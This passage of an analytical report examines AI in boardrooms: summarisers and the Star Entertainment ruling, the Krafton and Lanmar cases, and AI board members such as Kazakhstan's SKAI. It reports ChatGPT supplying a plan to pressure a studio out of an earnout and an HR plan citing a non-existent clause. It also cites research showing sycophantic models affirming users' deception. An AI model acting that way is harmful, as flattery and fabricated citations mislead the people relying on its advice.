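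In June 2026 Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. Both appealed on 14 July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Neilson reports in *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (2026) that Martin disputes the finding that a reasonable officer in her position must have informed the board. Her appeal matters to all Australian directors because they rely on officers like her to inform them.

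### Why the non-executive directors were not liable

ASIC's case against the seven non-executive directors failed, and ASIC did not appeal. Australian directors may rely on managers' information and advice without checking it, unless they know something that would make a careful director suspicious, or would know it if they were paying proper attention. Lawyers call this a red flag, and directors who see one have to ask questions.

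The non-executives had approved credit for junket operators by circular resolution, which directors sign without meeting. ASIC argued that they should have asked for fresh information about the operators' honesty. Lee found that they could reasonably consider only whether the operators could repay, because they could assume managers were still handling the other risks and would raise any serious problem. He thought ASIC's argument was "clouded by hindsight", according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026).

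ASIC also had to argue both that the executives had kept vital information from the board and that the board should have noticed anyway. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care* identifies the tension between these claims as a main reason for the result. None of the non-executives gave evidence, so the judge relied heavily on minutes and other documents from the time.

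Lee was not impressed by the minutes, which showed little sustained questioning except when a director named Sheppard pressed managers about how they assessed credit. In the penalty judgment, he warned readers not to mistake the directors' success in court for approval of how the board had worked. When the directors approved credit for Suncity, they could have refused and had a reason to agree, but they did not understand the grounds for the advice about where the money came from. They would fail the working test of meaningful human judgment on that point, although the law excused them.

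### Seven hundred pages and a few minutes

Star's directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. The packs were 300 to 700 pages long, according to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*, and Lee called them "Brobdingnagian electronic document dumps masquerading as board packs". At two minutes a page, a 500-page pack takes almost 17 hours to read.

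Lee agreed that "no rational person can evaluate all this material meaningfully in the time available". He described how directors read what looks central, skim what might matter and trust that managers would have flagged anything alarming. But he did not accept the volume as an excuse. He cited a 2011 ruling about the property group Centro, which held that a board can control the information it receives, so directors should send back a pack that is too long.

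Board packs grow partly because nobody gets into trouble for including too much. A manager who mentions a risk, even deep in the pack, can later say that the board knew, whereas leaving it out may require an explanation. Lee observed that a pack can become an insurance policy for the people who prepare it. Star's executives lacked even that protection, because their most serious information was not in the papers.

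### What the judge said about AI

Lee's comments on AI were obiter, meaning they did not affect the outcome and do not bind other judges. The two appeals concern what executives failed to disclose, not how directors read board papers, so they are unlikely to test those comments.

He thought it would be "jejune to deny" that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and found nothing inherently objectionable in this. He objected to "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries without any agreed policy, and to AI becoming an excuse for undisciplined board papers. AI may help directors understand their papers, he wrote, but "it cannot displace judgment", and the duty of care remains personal.

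Private use of AI matters because a summary changes what a director knows without anyone else noticing. If the finance director believes everyone has read the paper on junkets, she will not explain it at the meeting. Sharry and colleagues therefore want both directors and managers to disclose how they used AI on the board papers. If managers have already used AI to summarise the material, a director's AI summary may lose further information.

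Lee suggested that principled and open use of AI could relieve some of the overload. Maddocks, another law firm, reads him as adding the important limit that directors should get papers they can digest without putting them through AI first. On that reading, a board that buys a good summariser still has to make its papers manageable.

### What would have happened to the warning

Suppose one of Star's directors had been able to ask a current AI model to summarise the July 2018 papers. A 500-page pack might contain 200,000 words, so a two-page summary of 1,000 words would keep one word in 200. If the model divided the space evenly, a 200-word passage about Salon 95 would get a single word. The model therefore has to select what matters, and it is likely to rely on headings, repetition and the points that management lists as important. A passing reference by the chief executive has none of these.

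The chief executive would have decided how prominent the concern was in the papers, and the system would probably have left out a concern that was not prominent. The director would have no reason to suspect the omission, because the summary would look complete. A tired reader who skips page 300 knows that she skipped it.

She could have given the system a better instruction, such as to quote every passage about junkets, money laundering or the police, with page numbers, and this would very likely have found the reference. A director could already have searched the file for "Suncity" in 2018, but a language model can also find passages that describe the problem in different words. She would have needed to know what to ask, which was easier at Star than at most companies because money laundering through junkets was an obvious danger for a casino.

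The court decided that the information the non-executives had did not oblige them to make further enquiries, so even a director who read every page and found the reference might have moved on. The reference would have been useful if it had led someone to ask Bekier what the concerns about Salon 95 were. The real warnings were the email and the full KPMG report, and no summary of the July pack could have included the email, which wasn't in the pack.

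Sharry and colleagues suggest other uses of AI that might have helped more, such as looking for anomalies in the papers or checking what earlier boards had considered. A system that could search the company's own files might have found the email. Directors would then depend less on what managers chose to send, but they would risk doing the managers' job and would find it harder to say later that they could not have known.

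Newspapers had reported the allegations about Suncity before the board met on 15 August 2019, so Star's directors could have learned a lot without any access to the company's files. An AI system with web search would have found the reports in a minute, and a director could also have found them by reading the newspaper. The directors' main problem by then was that they were not asking enough questions, and an AI system is little help to a director who doesn't ask it anything.

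A summary might even have discouraged questions. The barrister for the non-executive directors told the court that papers about the junket operators had given them a "level of comfort", according to Capital Brief's *Justice Lee’s blunt message to boards*. A fluent summary that mentioned no problems would probably have given them more comfort. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment became more confident when they had an AI assistant, whether or not its answers were right.

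### Whether packs would get longer

The one natural limit on the length of a pack is that directors complain. If they all use summarisers, a 700-page pack is no more trouble to them than a 70-page one, and managers who want protection from blame can add whatever they like. AI also makes the extra pages easy to write. MinterEllison's *When risk gets lost in the noise* notes that some management teams already use it to draft summaries and pick out key risks.

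Nobody appears to have measured whether AI summaries lengthen board packs, and they could shorten packs if managers used them to cut repetition. But the incentives at Star favour longer packs. A board can resist by setting a page limit and asking managers to state, in their own names, the few risks that worry them most. That statement would be more useful than a summary of everything, and a manager who left out a known danger would find it hard to blame the length of the papers.

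### Who answers for an omission

Star's non-executives escaped liability because they could expect Bekier and Martin to tell them about serious problems. Nobody argued the statutory presumption that reliance is reasonable, so it did not affect the outcome. The expectation was fair because both executives had a legal duty to speak, and the court could question, fine and ban them if they did not. An AI summariser has no such duty, and fines or bans would not deter it.

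It therefore matters where a warning disappears. The last column of the table is inferred from the Star ruling, because no court has decided a case like the second or third.

| Where the warning disappears | Who left it out | Who probably answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pack, as with the email about Suncity | An executive who knew | The executive |
| In a summary that managers produced with AI | The system, and the manager who approved its work | The manager; also the directors, if they had reason to doubt the summary |
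| In a summary that a director produced at home | The system, on the director's instructions | The director, because managers did put the warning in the pack |

A director who uses her own summariser, like one who skims the papers, can therefore weaken the defence that worked at Star, because she can no longer argue that managers kept the warning from her. If the warning was a red flag, a court could find that a careful director would have seen it.

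Accountability also has limits. Bekier and Martin were both accountable in 2018 but still did not tell the board. The penalties came almost eight years later, after Star had lost far more than they amounted to. They may make other executives speak up sooner, but they came too late for Star's directors to get the information when they needed it.

A board can test summarization software before relying on it, which it can't do with an executive. Staff could insert 100 realistic warnings into old board packs and count how many reach the summary. Suppose 95 do. If a new pack contains ten serious warnings, each with the same independent chance of getting through, the probability that the summary includes all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That would give directors a good reason to keep reading the full packs. The test would not detect warnings that managers had left out of a pack, so directors would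 still have to ask managers about those.

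## Krafton and Lanmar: company leaders who followed ChatGPT

An AI summary of Star's board papers could have hidden a warning from the directors, but Changhan Kim, the chief executive of the South Korean games company Krafton, was warned clearly by a colleague. Kim then asked ChatGPT for help, and over the next month Krafton carried out most of the plan it produced. In March 2026 a Delaware judge, Lori Will (2026), ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that Krafton had broken its contract. Four months later an Australian judge ruled against two directors of the consulting firm Lanmar who had asked ChatGPT how to deal with a third.

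### A bonus that cost more than the sales

Krafton, best known for the shooting game PUBG, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021 for $500 million. The studio had made Subnautica, a game about surviving in an alien ocean. Krafton also promised the sellers an earnout, a later payment that depends on results. For each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, counted over the studio's best four consecutive quarters, Krafton would pay $3.12:

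earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million.

The payment would reach its cap at about $150 million in revenue. Between those two revenue figures, every extra dollar the studio earned would cost Krafton more than three dollars. Krafton would therefore save money if the studio's next big game came out after the earnout period, which ended in December 2025 unless the sellers extended it by six months.

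To guard against this, the contract let two founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, keep control of the studio, including its launch dates, for as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious offences such as fraud.

The studio planned to release Subnautica 2 in August 2025 in "early access", which means selling an unfinished game and improving it with players' comments. In May, Krafton's finance staff forecast that the release would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. They put the studio's value to Krafton at about $93.5 million. Kim had led the purchase and expected to be held responsible for it. He told a colleague that a director who was a "pushover" would be breaching his duty. But the earnout was part of the price Krafton had agreed to pay, and a director's duty to his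 company does not entitle the company to break its contracts.

### The warning and the plan

By the end of May, Kim was discussing the earnout with Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, and the company's legal department. On 2 June Park warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout if it dismissed the three leaders for cause, and that it might face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. She had already told him that the game was not in bad shape, which would make it hard to defend a claim that the studio was releasing it too early.

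After asking ChatGPT, Kim complained to Park that it too was starting to answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and he asked her to contact the legal department. Popular accounts leave this out. Gioino (2026), in *A gaming CEO asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying a $250 million*, writes that Kim "didn't call his lawyers", but they were already involved, and the first ChatGPT answer on record matched Park's view. Kim's word "starting" may mean that earlier answers had been more encouraging, but nobody can check because he deleted the chat.

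At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. Its options did not include paying what the contract required. Kim also asked the chatbot what to do if the talks failed and shared its "Response Strategy" with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy. Will found that Krafton acted on three of the chatbot's main proposals.

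| What ChatGPT proposed | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Tell the public that the dispute is about quality and fans' trust, not a large company against a small studio | Posted a message to fans on the studio's own websites, which falsely said that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the game's code | Took control of the studio's account on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, so that the studio could not release the game |
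| Prepare material for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter of demands from its legal department and collected evidence of Cleveland's work on films |

The plan also proposed special pay to keep key staff, and a mix of pressure and incentives to get moderates inside the studio to push for a compromise. Once Krafton controlled the Steam account, Gill began to negotiate. When the talks stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on 27 June that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date."

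On 1 July Krafton dismissed all three leaders. Its letters gave one reason, that they intended to release the game prematurely.

### What the board examined

Krafton also removed the three from Unknown Worlds's board and appointed three of its own people, who joined Park. That same day, the new board resolved that nobody could release Subnautica 2 without further review and a majority vote. According to the resolution, the directors had reviewed the game and agreed it was not ready. Will suspected this was a pretext. According to testimony, Krafton's own publishing team supported the release. Its creative director had written that the game should go into early access that year.

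The judgment contains no sign that the new directors examined whether the dismissals complied with the contract. At least two of the four knew that Kim had consulted ChatGPT, because he had told Park its answer about the earnout and shared its strategy with Yoon. The judgment gives no account of Krafton's own board discussing Project X. A board would normally expect to hear about a plan to escape a payment of up to $250 million, but we cannot tell from the case whether Krafton's board did. The case is evidence about a chief executive and his staff, and tells us little about how well directors supervise a chief executive who uses AI.

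### The ruling and the settlement

After the sellers sued, Krafton dropped its claim about the premature release and argued instead that the founders had secretly withdrawn from making games, and that all three leaders had downloaded company files, nearly 100,000 of them in McGuire's case. To justify the dismissals, Krafton had to prove an "intentional act of dishonesty", which Will interpreted as an act meant to deceive. She found that Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles long before it dismissed them, and that its finance staff had processed their pay cuts. She held that the downloads were wrong, but that the three had wanted to protect the studio's work from the takeover and had returned the files.

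Will reinstated Gill with full control over the launch and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She declared the new board's resolution ineffective where it limited him. She did not give the founders their jobs back, because they had already left the running of the studio to Gill. She also did not return Gill and the founders to the board, because Krafton owned the studio and could choose its directors. She extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and her ruling, to 15 September 2026.

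The judge left it to a second phase to decide whether Krafton owed the sellers damages for earnout money that its actions had cost them. According to Parreno (2026), in *Subnautica 2 Devs Are Getting Higher Bonuses Than They Were Contractually Obligated*, the two sides kept fighting over the launch but had settled by 1 July 2026. The game had sold four million copies in early access, and its developers were to receive larger bonuses than their contracts required. Gill left the studio again, as Holt (2026) reports in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*. Because the settlement ended the lawsuit, the court's main finding is its March ruling on the dismissals, and the question of damages remains undecided.

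### Lanmar's three owners

Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor were the directors of Lanmar, a defence consultancy in Canberra with about 40 employees, and each controlled a third of its shares. In early 2025 the firm was preparing a bid for a large naval contract. Drebber and O'Connor thought that Landes was contributing too little. One of their text messages to each other said he "needs to go", and another called him "a complete dud". *When artificial intelligence and the law collide* (Cole and Cooper), the law firm Sladen Legal's account of the ruling, reports that the two then asked ChatGPT how to deal with him.

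ChatGPT produced a document headed "HR problem resolution". It treated Landes as an employee and set out a procedure, called START, that suited managing staff, not resolving a dispute between owners. Some of its steps, such as moving business opportunities to companies that did not include Landes, could have put the two directors in breach of their duties. The last step was to remove him from management and leave him as more of a passive shareholder. Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom: what Australian courts are telling directors*, adds that ChatGPT cited a clause of the company's constitution that did not exist.

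When the two presented the plan, Landes replied in writing that he was a director, not a member of staff, according to The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. They carried on, and over the following months they hired people without him, demanded that he hand over the accounts and payroll, told the firm's bankers not to speak to him and shut him out of the naval bid. They also outvoted him on a resolution to defer dividends.

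Whether Landes was an employee or an owner mattered because he had money in the firm. An employee who loses his job can take his skills elsewhere, but Landes would still have owned a third of a company that he had no say in running and that had stopped paying him dividends. Australian law gives shareholders a remedy for "oppression", which means commercially unfair treatment by the people in control. Shutting an owner out of management can be oppressive if nobody makes him a reasonable offer for his shares.

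In his judgment of 10 July 2026, *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*, Justice Ashley Black found that this had happened, although he thought that Drebber and O'Connor probably did believe that Landes was underperforming. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they had made Landes offers that would have required him to give up his shares and board seat immediately but paid him in instalments over at least 18 months. Landes wanted the other two to buy him out, but Black rejected both sides' valuations and so had no price at which to order a buyout. He appointed a receiver to sell all of Lanmar's shares, including Drebber's and O'Connor's.

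Cole and Cooper suggest that a reasonable offer might have cured the oppression and even won the two directors the case. Black wrote that the directors' "research did not extend to taking legal advice." Any company lawyer could have told them about making such an offer.

### Who chose the question

Kim asked how to avoid a payment, and the two Lanmar directors asked how to deal with a colleague. Each question already contained a decision. Once Kim had asked what to do if the talks failed, any helpful answer would list ways to pressure the studio. If Drebber and O'Connor described Landes as a colleague who was not doing his share of the work, a staff procedure was a natural reply. A lawyer would probably have asked first who owned the company. A language model can respond with the same question, but it will often answer straight away, and its answer then looks complete.

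Park and Landes could have corrected the question, and events proved them both right. Krafton was sued and did not escape the earnout by dismissing the leaders, and Landes was not an employee. But neither was in a strong position to insist, because Park worked for Kim and the others wanted to remove Landes. According to Simpson Grierson, Chief Justice Bell, in the lecture discussed earlier, called the boardroom the crucible of debate, dissent and challenge and warned that AI may erode this. At Krafton and Lanmar somebody dissented, but the companies' leaders had a written plan and followed it anyway.

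Human advisers can also accept the question they are given without challenging it. Krafton's legal department wrote the letter of demands that matched ChatGPT's proposal, and Yoon suggested the takeover himself. RBC's bankers made a low bid for Rural/Metro look fair. A chatbot differs mainly in that it is available at any hour and has no career or licence to lose. A lawyer asked to help a client evade a contract may refuse, or at least put her doubts in writing to protect herself.

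### What the research on sycophancy adds

ChatGPT accepted Kim's aim, but its first recorded answer did not flatter him. Accepting a user's aim and sycophancy are separate problems, though a user may have trouble telling them apart. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026, provides the best evidence on how sycophancy affects people. The 2025 version compared the replies of 11 leading models with people's replies to questions about personal conduct. The models affirmed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

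Two experiments with 1,604 people then tested the effect. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either an affirming reply or a more critical one. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be affirming or not. People who received affirming replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the system more and were more inclined to use it again. Companies that train their systems on users' ratings may therefore be rewarding affirming replies.

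In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that the affirming replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their side. This only suggests an explanation, but it fits Lanmar well. Two of the three colleagues in that dispute described it to a chatbot, and the plan they got back overlooked the most important fact about the third.

Krafton fits less well, because Kim pressed on after an unwelcome answer. The participants in these experiments were not executives deciding for a company, and they were asked what they would do about a quarrel, not tracked to see what they did. Executives might resist flattery better because they have lawyers and colleagues to consult, or worse because many of those colleagues depend on them and have their own reasons to agree. In the experiment on Nvidia's share price, executives grew more confident after using ChatGPT than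 after talking to peers, which points towards worse resistance, though the experiment did not test sycophancy. A better test would give executives the same commercial dispute and either a flattering or a blunt chatbot, then count how many asked for legal advice before acting.

### Whether the chatbot changed anything

Perhaps the leaders would have done much the same without ChatGPT, and it only helped them write up decisions they had already made. Kim thought that Krafton had overpaid, and he was considering dismissals before the first chat in the court's account. He had already asked Cleveland on 20 May whether there was any need to rush the release. Before the Lanmar directors consulted ChatGPT, they had written that Landes had to go, and Lawyerly describes them as relying on the chatbot's advice only in part.

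The evidence supports this for Krafton's aims but not for all of its methods. Will found that ChatGPT suggested Project X and that Krafton followed most of the strategy. But Krafton had a strategy department and a legal team, which could have thought of seizing the publishing account themselves. With the same chief executive and $191.8 million at stake, Krafton would probably have ended up in court even without ChatGPT.

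The chatbot probably mattered more at Lanmar. The two directors had no lawyer, and they understood the dispute only through a document about managing staff. Without it, they would still have wanted to remove Landes, but they might have had to ask someone how, and that person might have mentioned his shares.

Kim would come close to passing the working test of meaningful human judgment. Both Park and ChatGPT had told him that the earnout would be hard to escape, and he knew why. He showed that he could reject advice by rejecting theirs, and he had his own reasons. The test asks whether a decision belongs to the person who made it, so a decision can pass and still break a contract. Drebber and O'Connor also had their own reasons, but they failed the test on understanding because they did not know that the advice they received rested on the wrong area of law.

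Neither judge decided whether relying on a chatbot breaches a director's duty of care. Krafton lost because it broke its contract with the studio's sellers, and the business judgment rule, which protects directors' decisions, does not excuse a breach of contract. The Lanmar ruling depended on whether the two directors had treated a shareholder unfairly. If Krafton's own shareholders had sued Kim over what the episode cost the company, the court would have had to consider how well he had informed himself. His best evidence would have been that he consulted Park and the legal department, but the sellers' lawyers had already shown how he responded to Park's advice.

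### Chat logs in court

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents, and these can include conversations with a chatbot. The law firm Van Ness Feldman points out that employees are likely to use AI for the kinds of problems that end in litigation, such as disputes, dismissals and contracts.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the one about cancelling the earnout. Evidence of the chats survived because he had told Park in a message what the chatbot answered and had passed the later strategy to Yoon. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) describes the chats as evidence that Krafton's stated reasons for the dismissals were a pretext. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) blames the chats in its title for the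 strategy's failure. Krafton would probably have lost without them, since it could not show dishonesty and kept changing its reasons, but the chats made its motive much easier to see.

Deleting logs can be worse than keeping them, because a court may assume that the missing documents would have hurt the person who destroyed them. Van Ness Feldman thinks Kim exposed himself to that assumption. Will noted the deletion in a footnote and did not say that she held it against him. According to a commentary on Mondaq, directors must preserve relevant records, including AI material, once they anticipate a lawsuit. Park had warned Kim about a lawsuit just before Kim turned to ChatGPT on 2 June. ChatGPT later wrote him a strategy that included advice for Krafton to log all communications.

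Conversations with a lawyer are usually confidential, but American courts disagree about conversations with a chatbot. The Mondaq commentary describes a Michigan ruling that protected a man's AI-assisted drafts because he had prepared them for his own lawsuit. Directors could not rely on this protection for everyday work, because it covers preparation for litigation and may not cover even the minutes of a meeting about a lawsuit.

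The risk of disclosure could make directors less frank. A careful director might want to ask a chatbot how a new product could injure someone. If the product later does injure someone, a lawyer could cite her question as proof that she knew of the danger. To avoid that, she might not ask, or might ask on a private account. Neely reports that the plan to remove Landes circulated through private accounts, where a company is less likely to find and stop it.

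But a chat log also preserves the question, the answer and the order of events, which minutes usually leave out. Kim's messages show that he had heard the objections before he adopted the plan. Without them, Will would have had to weigh one side's account of those weeks against the other's. Neely concludes that the danger for directors comes from the record rather than the tool, but a good record can also protect them. A director who asked an AI for the strongest case against a deal, checked two of its claims and wrote down why she still disagreed would have better evidence of her own judgment than most minutes provide.

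Once directors know this, some will write prompts to impress a future judge, much as Rural/Metro's minutes described supervision that had not taken place. A director can type three sceptical questions into a chatbot in a minute and never read the answers. The dates make this harder to fake, since no one would trust a log in which every doubt appears on the evening after the vote.

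## AI in a director's seat: Kazakhstan's SKAI and a Wharton–INSEAD experiment

Krafton's chief executive and the two Lanmar directors asked ChatGPT for advice but made the decisions themselves. A few organisations have gone further and treated an AI system as a member of the board. In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected one to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's shares in the country's largest companies. Six weeks later, Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues (2025) reported in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* that a board made up entirely of AI agents had outperformed boards of human executives.

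### Seven boards and one business case

The researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the French business school INSEAD, set up six boards of executives and one of AI agents, and gave all seven the same business case and agenda. The AI agents talked to one another without human help. INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes the AI board as a simulation in which the agents followed ordinary board procedure and used a structured memory to keep track of the discussion.

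Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, gives a fuller account in the magazine of Britain's Institute of Directors. The meetings lasted two hours and produced transcripts. The human boards then assessed themselves, and independent experts and AI assessors rated all seven boards on eight criteria:

- the quality of the decision
- how easily the company could implement it
- collective learning
- directors' participation
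- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

Both the human and the AI assessors rated the AI board higher on almost everything. They found that the human boards kept revisiting their options without settling on a strategy, and seldom turned their ideas into concrete targets. Members engaged little with the papers and missed chances to support their arguments with data. The AI board cited figures from the papers, resolved discrepancies between them during the discussion, and ended with clear resolutions and next steps. It was weaker on the informal side of a board's work, such as building trust.

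Stern quotes the assessors' remarks but gives no scores, and does not say whether they knew which board was AI. That would have been hard to hide if every speaker in the transcript remembered the figures and followed the discussion throughout. AI assessors might also prefer text that resembles their own, although the human experts broadly agreed with them.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one AI board. If all seven boards had been equally good and their ratings had differed only by luck, the AI board would still have had a one-in-seven chance of coming first. Using eight criteria helps less than it seems to, because a board that looks well organised will probably score highly on several of them. The researchers could have run the AI board a hundred times on the same case at little cost. If it had recommended expansion in 60 runs and withdrawal in 40, each run might have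 looked like a clear decision, but a real board would want to know about the split.

### What the ratings leave out

The assessors judged discussions and plans, and no company carried the plans out. A clear resolution can still be a mistake. Trans Union's directors reached one in two hours, and assessors might have called them hesitant if they had waited a day for a valuation. The assessors would probably have marked the board down for its use of facts, which was its worst failing, but under these criteria boards score higher for decisiveness even when waiting is the better decision.

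The executives also had less reason to read the papers than directors do, because no shareholder could sue them over a business case. But Star Entertainment's directors had strong reasons to read theirs and still struggled to get through them. The finding that people come to board meetings badly prepared is therefore believable, and preparation is probably where the AI board had its greatest advantage.

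An AI agent risks nothing by disagreeing. Maria Park took some risk when she told Krafton's chief executive that his plan would probably fail, which gave him reason to take her more seriously. An agent playing a sceptical director will object every time if instructed to, so its objections are reliable but easy to ignore. If all the agents ran on the same model, they probably also shared the same blind spots, like directors who have all read the same AI summary.

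The experiment compared human boards with an AI board but did not test a mixed board, which is what most companies would consider. In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves describe bringing AI into a company's executive meetings for a year while the company was making several strategic moves. They concluded that AI was valuable to the team because it differed from the people. Their account covers one company, and nobody can tell how its strategy would have turned out without AI.

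An older experiment did measure results, though only in a game. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a simulated car company whose chief executive could be a person or OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Entrepreneur, the 344 participants included senior executives at a South Asian bank and college students, and the aim was to raise the company's market value without being fired by a virtual board. GPT-4o did better on profit and market share but handled unpredictable shocks badly, and the board was then quicker to dismiss it. Current models are far stronger, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but it does show why ratings of a plan are an incomplete test, since GPT-4o's plans looked good until conditions changed.

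The Wharton and INSEAD researchers recommend using AI boards to rehearse discussions, test options and find blind spots, but do not propose replacing directors. Stanislav Shekshnia, one of the two lead researchers, told Stern that AI could also observe a real meeting and point out when the discussion had drifted or a colleague had not yet spoken. His most ambitious suggestion is a system with a human voice that can ask to speak at any time, almost as a member would. Valery Yakubovich, the other lead researcher, said he could not foresee being sure that AI would avoid major mistakes, and warned that a single mistake can escalate quickly.

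### SKAI joins Samruk-Kazyna's board

Earlier AI "directors" had no vote. In 2014 the Hong Kong investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that a system called VITAL was joining its board, but VITAL was only an observer because the law did not allow non-human directors (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023, *Competent but Rigid*). Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company gave its system, Aiden Insight, an observer's seat in 2024.

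On 26 September 2025, Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI would vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. The fund presented SKAI to the president at a technology forum on 2 October. The government is the fund's only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board. The fund controls much of Kazakhstan's oil, gas, uranium, railway and electricity industries, and the president put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026).

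Nurlan Zhakupov, chief executive of Samruk-Kazyna, called SKAI's appointment "a quantum leap". SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio. *First in the Region* (2025), the fund's announcement, says SKAI analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008.

The fund has described SKAI's training only in general terms. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the fund uploaded all board documents from 2008 onwards and trained SKAI on them. That could mean that the documents changed the model itself, or that the system looks them up when it answers. The difference matters to the other directors because a system that looks up documents can show them the passage it used, which they can then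 check.

Past decisions are also a doubtful guide to good ones. Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's ineffective boards of directors. A system that learned from 17 years of a weak board's decisions could entrench the board's habits, for example by classifying a type of transaction as normal because the board had always approved it.

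### What SKAI did as a director

SKAI first took part in a meeting in October 2025, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. According to the prime minister's office, board members asked how efficiently the fund was carrying out its projects, and SKAI reported that the fund had bought goods worth 721 billion tenge from domestic producers, 75% more than a year earlier. The prime minister, who was chairing the meeting, was pressing the fund to support those producers, so SKAI's only contribution in the official account was good news about one of the chairman's priorities.

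The same account lists 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, which is puzzling because there are fewer contracts than producers. A digit may be missing, since the account lists 7,227 contracts for 2025. The press office could easily have made the mistake, but if SKAI gave the board that figure, an attentive director should have asked about it.

Zhakupov said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, according to Birchall. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, in *Board of Directors and its Committees*, records that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election, but not how it voted. The report attributes every absence, including SKAI's, to "objective reasons". SKAI does not sit on the committees that examine matters before the board votes. The audit committee alone met 20 times in 2025.

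The report also shows that the board held 16 of its 21 meetings that year by absentee ballot. Since only five meetings took place in person, at least two of the seven after SKAI's election must have been absentee votes, and SKAI must have taken part in at least one. A person had to give it the papers and submit its ballot. In a vote without a discussion, SKAI could influence the other members only through its analysis, if they read any of it.

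These gaps help explain why Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. The fund first announced SKAI as an independent member, but its descriptions have since become more modest. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report, lists eight board members including SKAI, but only four independent ones, all human. Its *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls SKAI a platform used in the board's work. Even so, the fund wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years as it extends its AI assistants to its companies.

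### A director the law did not allow

Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that the appointment breaches national law, Birchall reports. The most detailed account of the problem is *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* by Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase. Article 54 of the law on joint stock companies allows only a natural person (a human being) to be a director. A separate law governs the fund and takes precedence where the two conflict. When an association of minority shareholders complained, the fund cited a provision of that law under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Ospanov points out that this provision doesn't address who is eligible to be a director. On the fund's reading, the government could presumably elect a company as a director.

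Article 54 also forbids directors to delegate their duties. Ospanov notes that people must upload SKAI's documents, set up its participation in meetings and perhaps sign its absentee ballots, and that a court could see this as delegation. The fund has not explained who signs the ballots. If an employee does, SKAI's vote depends on someone who answers to the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise.

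An unlawful director could make the board's decisions open to challenge, including decisions to issue bonds or buy large stakes in companies. But the law allows a challenge only from directors who missed the vote or opposed the decision, and from shareholders if the decision harmed their interests or the company's. The fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a lawsuit is unlikely. Ospanov still advises the fund's business partners to ask for written compensation terms in case a decision turns out to be invalid. If the human directors had enough votes and a quorum without SKAI, a court would have good reason to let the decision stand.

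SKAI still had its seat in June 2026, when HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for Kazakhstan's national railway, described it as an additional member "on a pilot basis". The month before, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) said that the board consisted of "eight people", including SKAI.

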